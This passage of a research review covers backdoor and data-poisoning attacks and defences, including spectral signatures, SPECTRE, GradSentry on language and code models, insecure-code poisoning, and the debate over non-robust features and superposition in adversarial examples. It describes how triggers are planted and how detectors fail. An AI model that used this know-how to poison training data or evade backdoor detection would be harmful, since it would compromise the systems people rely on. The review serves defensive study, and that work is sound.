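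SPECTRE did worse than the older method in all six tests that include both, even though Khaddaj and colleagues used its published code. Hayase and colleagues had found the opposite, so neither ranking necessarily holds in general.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, spectral scores ranked poisoned pictures above clean ones only 54.5% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. This more recent result is also hard to explain, and the paper proposes no mechanism for it.

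The method that Khaddaj and colleagues proposed was the most consistent of those they tested, but it required training 100,000 networks for each setting, compared with two for the spectral method. This took 16 graphics processors about a day. The new method also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 points, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 for spectral signatures. Inverse Self-Paced Learning, an earlier defence based on how training examples affect a model's behaviour rather than on representations, scored higher than the new method in six of the eight tests.

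### Can anyone tell a trigger from a natural feature?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues more broadly that no defence can detect backdoors in general. Robust statistics can identify outliers because it assumes something about the clean data, such as a bell-shaped distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs, so a defender cannot say in advance what a clean set of cat pictures should look like.

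To illustrate this, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A network trained on these pictures became more likely to classify other things as cats when a hat appeared on them. The hats therefore work as a trigger, but every altered picture still shows a cat and has the right label. Someone photographing cats in hats could have produced similar data without intending an attack.

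Their other example involves no tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make a network trained on ordinary ImageNet classify the picture as "tennis ball". Anyone could exploit this just as they would a planted backdoor, but the training set contains no poisoned images to remove.

Every defence therefore depends on some assumption about the data or the attack. The 2018 method and SPECTRE assume *latent separability*, meaning that poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the network's representations. Attackers who know that a defence relies on latent separability can design attacks that defeat it.

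Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They count any yes-or-no property of a picture as a feature, such as whether it contains a red square. Let g(k) be the network's average margin in favour of the given label, on pictures with that feature, when exactly k training pictures have it. The strength of the feature is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

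or how much one more such picture changes the result.

They justify the assumption by arguing that a backdoor must have a strong effect to be useful. Without poisoned pictures, the network should not respond to the trigger, so g(0) is low. After a successful attack g is high, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first.

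To find the strongest feature, they train many networks on random halves of the data and record which pictures each network was trained on. They use these records to estimate how much each training picture affects the result on every other. They then search for groups of pictures that strongly support one another, and remove the 10% of training pictures that appear most often in these groups.

This assumption can fail too. In the second dirty-label test, the networks learned the trigger fully from half the data, so more poisoned pictures made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed the problem by training on 30% of the data instead. But they diagnosed it by examining the poisoned pictures, and a real defender wouldn't know which pictures were poisoned.

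Rare but harmless data also remain a problem. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, since a few extra pictures of it quickly improve accuracy on that breed. A defence that removes the strongest feature could therefore remove those harmless pictures. One reviewer of the 2018 paper had raised a similar objection.

In the 2022 thesis *Towards machine learning models robust to adversarial examples and backdoor attacks*, Makelov, one of the lead authors, mentions preliminary evidence that this kind of framework also applies to tabular data and decision trees.

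None of this refutes the 2018 theorem, which guarantees detection only when the two groups are far enough apart. Khaddaj and colleagues agree that defences based on latent separability work against a broad range of attacks, but their argument rules out reading the theorem as a guarantee against backdoors in general. The experiments are more damaging because they concern the 2018 paper's empirical claim that training tends to amplify a trigger until the groups separate. For some simple dirty-label attacks on the same dataset, either the groups did not separate or the algorithm failed to exploit the separation.

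### Code, speech and language models

Much of the recent testing concerns models that read or write computer code. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted the method to these models by scoring examples along the top ten or more directions of variation instead of one. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), Le, Le-Cong and colleagues asked whether the settings that later researchers copied from this adaptation were effective.

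In their main experiment, Le and colleagues used CodeBERT and CodeT5 to summarise Python functions in plain English. The backdoor made the models describe any function containing the trigger as safely loaded from disk. Le and colleagues combined three types of trigger with poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and tried 28 settings of the defence on each combination, making 252 experiments in total.

With the usual settings, the attack still succeeded at least 98% of the time in four of the nine scenarios. Better settings lowered the success rate in five. The largest drop was from 100% to 4%, but another was only from 100% to 99%. These lower rates are best cases, because Le and colleagues picked the best settings after measuring the attack's success, which a defender could not do without knowing the trigger.

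No setting worked everywhere. At a poison rate of 1%, the attack succeeded 11% of the time on average when the defence used ten or more directions, and 98% when it used three or fewer. At higher rates, fewer directions did slightly better, though the differences were within the margin of error. A defender who doesn't know the poison rate therefore has to guess how many directions to use as well as how many examples to remove.

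Le and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a newer model, at a 1% poison rate. Using 50 directions instead of 10 halved the attack's success rate for two types of trigger, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%. For the simplest type, which inserts the same code every time, the success rate stayed at 100%.

The purity of the remaining data was a much better predictor of whether the backdoor survived than the share of poisoned examples the defence caught, which was a poor guide. In a test on spoken commands in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), the spectral method removed 70% of the poisoned recordings but also 43% of the clean ones. The ratio of poisoned to clean recordings therefore fell only by about half, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

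Poisoning without a trigger is even harder to detect. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested three models that write code from a description. Improta poisoned between 5% and 20% of 1,200 training examples by replacing their code with insecure code that did the same job, leaving the descriptions unchanged.

Spectral signatures did best on CodeT5+ at 20% poisoning, where half of the flagged examples were poisoned and the method missed three quarters of the poisoned ones. On CodeBERT at the same rate, only 3% of the flagged examples were poisoned, while flagging examples at random would have given about 20%. Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security flaws, did much better than the spectral method at every poison rate. These results show a limit of spectral signatures on code, but they do not test the 2018 claim, which covers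 only attacks with a trigger.

Direct evidence is scarcer for chatbots and other general language models. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) list spectral signatures and SPECTRE among the forerunners of their defence, but note that many such methods suit only images or classification. They did not include either in their comparison.

GradSentry also examines a spectrum, but for one training example at a time. It computes the gradient, the change that the example would make to the model's final layer, and measures how evenly that change is spread over different directions. The spread tends to be more even for poisoned examples, perhaps because they teach the normal task and the backdoor at once. Since GradSentry scores each example alone, it needs neither classes nor a large clean majority. On Llama-2-7B, an older open model, it reduced the attack's success to zero in all 16 combinations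 of four question-answering datasets and four attacks. It flagged every poisoned example, but on one dataset more than 40% of the examples it flagged were clean.

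## Are adversarial examples caused by real patterns in the data?

A backdoor works because an attacker has tied a meaningless pattern to a label in the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which Tran wrote with five co-authors, argues that ordinary datasets already contain patterns that an attacker can exploit without tampering with the data. It claims that some of these patterns mean nothing to people but help predict the label. A network trained only for accuracy uses them just as it uses ears and tails, and an attacker can fool it by slightly changing those patterns.

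The 2019 account is that a network can be vulnerable to adversarial examples because it has learned its data well. Most earlier explanations treated these examples as defects. They suggested that the network might have fitted quirks of a limited training set, or that any image made up of thousands of numbers might be bound to lie close to images it misclassifies. If overfitting were the only cause, better models would also be more robust.

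### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is *useful* if, for some ρ > 0,

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. In other words, f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is *robust* if it stays useful after the worst allowed perturbation δ, so that for some γ > 0,

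E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful *non-robust* feature meets the first condition, but a small perturbation can reverse its link with the label.

Suppose each input consists of only two numbers. The class averages are (3, 0.3) and (−3, −0.3), and within each class the numbers have standard deviations of 3 and 0.1. For bell-shaped data like this, the most accurate rule weights each number by its class average divided by its variance, which gives the score

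x₁/3 + 30x₂.

A positive score means class +1. A typical member of that class scores 1 + 9 = 10. If an attacker lowers x₂ by 0.6, the score becomes 1 − 9 = −8 and the rule gives the wrong answer. Yet x₂ is the better feature on clean data. By itself it classifies 99.9% of examples correctly, compared with 84% for x₁. The attack lowers the usefulness of x₂ from 0.95 to −0.95, while the same change to x₁ lowers its usefulness only from 0.71 to 0.57.

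Ilyas and colleagues also worked out what adversarial training does to data of this kind, in a slightly simplified version of the problem. The trained model learns the true class averages but replaces the true covariance matrix Σ with a larger one,

Σᵣ = Σ/2 + I/λ + (Σ/λ + Σ²/4)^(1/2),

where I is the identity matrix and λ shrinks as the attacker's budget grows. With λ = 10, the variance assigned to x₂ rises from 0.01 to 0.137, while that of x₁ barely changes. The score becomes roughly 0.33x₁ + 2.19x₂. A typical example now scores 1.64 before the attack and 0.32 after it, so the answer stays right. The price is that accuracy on clean data drops from 99.9% to about 95%. Such a trade-off isn't inevitable, since the paper also describes a dataset for which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training misses it.

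### Building datasets to test the claim

Nobody can list the features of real photographs in this way, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate them. Their "robustified" dataset keeps mainly the features that an adversarially trained (robust) network uses. For each CIFAR-10 training picture x, they started from an unrelated training picture and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps until the robust network gave it nearly the same representation as x. They then gave the new picture x's label. Any feature that the robust network ignores should come from the unrelated starting picture, so it should not help predict the label.

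They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on normal ones. The table gives its accuracy in per cent. ε is the maximum straight-line (ℓ2) distance allowed between the original and altered pictures. At ε = 0.5, a change spread evenly over the picture would move each colour value by less than 1% of its range.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
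|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on normal pictures | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, on normal pictures | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, on robustified pictures | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, on control pictures | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The control pictures came from the same procedure, but with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. Training on them produced almost no robustness, so the procedure alone doesn't explain the 48.2%. The training data must affect vulnerability, because changing only the data made ordinary training produce a fairly robust model. That model is still far less robust than an adversarially trained one, partly because robustified pictures differ from normal ones. On unseen pictures altered in the same way, the model's accuracy under attack was 62%.

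The other test used pictures that look mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong label t for each training picture, then changed the picture slightly so that an ordinary network would classify it as t:

x_adv = the picture x′ with the lowest loss L(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

They stored the result with the label t. A person looking at the training set might see a cat labelled "deer", with no visible reason for the label. In one version they chose t at random, and in the other they always used the class that came after the original one in the list. New networks trained on these sets still classified many normal test pictures correctly.

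| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed pictures, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed label shift | 43.7 | 64.4 |

(Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "insect".)

Accuracy was lower in the fixed-shift experiment, but the result is stronger evidence. In that training set, every visible cat is labeled "deer". A network that relied on what people see would therefore label a normal cat "deer", while one that relied on the faint patterns added by the attack would label it "cat". The CIFAR-10 network gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues built the training set by attacking a robust network instead, it gave the true label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of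 the time.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the mislabelled-data experiment to medical images. Even a trained radiologist would see the altered images as unchanged but wrongly labelled. The paper reports that useful non-robust features are common in medical images too.

### Why the same attack fools different networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different design and separate training data. This is hard to explain if adversarial examples come from random defects in each network. The 2019 paper's explanation is that networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features affects them all.

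Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the fixed-shift pictures, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. The designs that scored highest on normal test pictures after this training were also the ones fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after normal training. The pattern fits the explanation, though five designs are a small sample.

### The debate in *Distill*

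In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. The paper's six authors answered them in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the random-label result. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. Random labels are unrelated to this feature at first, but the attack moves it 0.1 towards the assigned label in every picture, which creates a weak correlation that a network could learn. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. On the random-label set it reached 23.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Goh compared this with 88%, the original paper's ImageNet figure. The matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so the possible leak is proportionally larger than Goh suggested.

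On the fixed-shift set, the same classifier reached only 6.8% accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed this set partly to counter such leakage. If the data contained only cats and dogs, every cat would be labeled "dog", so the feature would start with a correlation of −1. The attack could raise that only to −0.9, and a classifier relying on the feature would still choose the wrong class. Goh agreed that the fixed-shift result was stronger, which makes the 43.7% better evidence than the 63.3%.

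A more direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that seem to carry no useful features. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks and searched for perturbations that made the target network choose the wrong label while the other ten kept the right one. The search minimised

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where f is the target network, the fᵢ are the ten others, t is the wrong label and y the right one. These examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time under an ℓ∞ limit, almost as often as standard ones. But they fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard examples.

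Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-shift experiment with them. The resulting network learned the shifted labels, as a person would have from the same training pictures. It gave normal test pictures their shifted labels 75.9% of the time and their true labels only 2.5% of the time.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can become vulnerable even when the data contain no obvious weak direction. Each picture in the toy dataset was all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple rule can separate the black pictures from the white ones even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. But after Nakkiran trained a network until it fit nearly all 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 reversed almost every answer. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data.

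Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that useful features were the sole cause, and a footnote in their paper allows for others. They had claimed that fixing defects in models will not remove adversarial examples as long as models also use non-robust features. They added that Nakkiran's examples support their account of transfer, since the examples from which a new network learned nothing also failed to fool other networks. This is a good answer to the charge that the two results contradict each other, though their paper's title suggests that useful features are the sole cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction, separating attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not.

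In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues cited the 43.7% and 16.2% as evidence that networks learn more from the non-robust features than from the robust ones in the fixed-shift set. This part of the reply is weaker, because in Nakkiran's replication, which kind of feature had more influence depended on the attack. With standard ℓ∞ attacks, the network gave true labels 23.7% of the time and shifted ones 40.4%. With ℓ2 attacks, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. The non-robust features were useful in both cases.

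Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous, because for any robust feature one can write down a fragile one that gives the same values on all real data. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definition is too loose but argued that their experiments show something stronger. If networks relied on features that combine a useful robust part with a useless fragile part, an attack would change only the fragile part. A network trained on the fixed-shift set would then connect the useful part with the wrong label and do badly on normal pictures.

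Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the perturbations weren't needed. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, used it to label the training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on those unaltered pictures with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the network that produced them, a form of *distillation*.

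The authors replied that they agree, provided that the first network passes useful features to the second. For example, if a network labels a horse on grass a "frog", a new network trained on that label may learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs. The labels on Nakkiran's examples also match the original network's answers, but a new network trained on those examples doesn't learn to classify normal pictures, so distillation alone cannot explain the 2019 result.

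Nakkiran pointed out that the fixed-shift result implies a way to poison data. An attacker could leave every label correct and perturb every training picture slightly towards the next class. By symmetry, the trained network should then give shifted labels to normal pictures about 43.7% of the time, labelling cats as birds and dogs as deer. Unlike a backdoor, this attack needs no trigger, but it requires access to the whole training set.

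### Are the patterns real?

A pattern can predict a label without being a property of the object in the picture. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020), a philosopher's response to the 2019 paper, compares non-robust features to lens flares. A flare reliably shows where the light source is, but the lens helps to create it. Buckner calls such patterns *artifacts* and argues that non-robust features may be artifacts of how deep networks process pictures. They may also be real properties that people cannot see, like colours in a bird's feathers that only animals with an extra type of colour receptor can see.

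Buckner proposes several tests, one of which is to look for the same feature with many different methods. Attacks that transfer between network designs are some evidence of this kind, but image classifiers share much of their design and training. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises a 2023 argument that non-robust features are useful only in supervised learning, where a network trains on labelled examples. If so, "real patterns in the data" is too strong a description, because the usefulness of these features depends partly on the training task.

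The same 2026 paper finds that robust models do better than standard ones on some unaltered test pictures, and attributes this to non-robust features that mislead the standard models. This is compatible with the 2019 definition, which only requires a feature to help on average.

### Superposition as an explanation

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, investigate whether adversarial examples result from how networks store features. A layer that represents each input with n numbers can hold only n features in perpendicular directions. Networks appear to store many more by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call *superposition*. The overlap does little harm on normal inputs because only a few features are active at once.

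An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The perturbation looks like noise because the 50 features may be unrelated to the target or to one another.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in a small model trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. The model stores more features in superposition when each is rarely active. They trained 30 models on inputs with different levels of feature activity and found that vulnerability generally rose with superposition, apart from one marked dip where the models stored features in opposite pairs. In the reverse experiment, adversarial training reduced superposition. But many of these models were more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features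 must matter as well as their number.

They could measure feature overlap only indirectly in a real network, ResNet18. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a representation from a few entries in a large dictionary of features, a task that should be harder when more features overlap. The autoencoders made smaller errors on networks with stronger adversarial training. Adversarial examples also activated more dictionary features than clean pictures did, 351 compared with 126 in the last group of layers. A weaker, one-step attack raised that number only to 128.

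Gorton and Lewis admit that they had no way to manipulate superposition in real models, so they could not show that it causes vulnerability there or measure how much it contributes. They say they have no other explanation for the smaller autoencoder errors, but the 2019 account may provide one. If adversarial training stops a network from using non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store, and less superposition could be a side effect of its robustness.

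### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two explanations conflict only if each is meant to be complete. Ilyas and colleagues ask which patterns in the data a network uses, while Gorton and Lewis ask how the network stores them. Gorton and Lewis explain the mislabelled-data result by saying that attacks encode mixtures of "genuinely useful circuits", which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues concluded in 2019.

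Further tests by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, support a combined view. They built small networks that must squeeze many classes through a narrow layer, and derived the most damaging perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where W maps the input into the narrow layer and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Perturbations found by ordinary gradient search matched this prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random perturbations score about 0. The true class never changed, because they could recompute it after each attack.

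Stevinson and colleagues also found that attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the networks arranged their features differently and 98% of the time when they arranged them similarly. Correlations in the training data shape these arrangements. Both accounts therefore trace transfer to the data, one through shared features and the other through shared overlaps between features.

They also added narrow layers to vision transformers, which gives some control over superposition in a realistic network, at least near its output. The attacks had the predicted structure on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The example with x₁ and x₂ illustrates why it is not necessary. It has two features, two dimensions and no superposition, yet a change of 0.6 defeats it.

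### Adversarial training as a limit on features

If ordinary training accepts any useful feature, a designer who wants a network to use the features people use has to add that requirement. Tran and the same five colleagues developed this idea in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). A *prior* here is a restriction built in before the network sees any data. For example, convolutional layers build in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture, although the study of shifted images showed that networks follow this assumption imperfectly. Adversarial training adds the assumption that small perturbations don't matter.

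They tested the effect by changing the pixels of one picture until its representation matched that of a second, unrelated picture. With an ordinary network, the result still looked almost exactly like the first picture. With a robust network, it resembled the second, even when the second belonged to a class absent from the training data. Changing a picture to maximise a single number in a robust representation also produced recognisable patterns, such as insect legs.

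This approach became the central argument of Tran's 2020 thesis, which treats adversarial training as a constraint on which patterns a model may use, as well as a defence. Tran argues that the constraint makes a model's decisions easier to interpret and its errors easier to diagnose. It also lets people edit, blend and generate images using the classifier's own representations.

The thesis reports that robust training often helps to detect poisoned data, and the constraint may also explain why. A robust network should ignore many of the faint patterns that differ between clean pictures of a class, but still respond to a large change such as a trigger pixel. That would leave less ordinary variation to hide the poisoned pictures.
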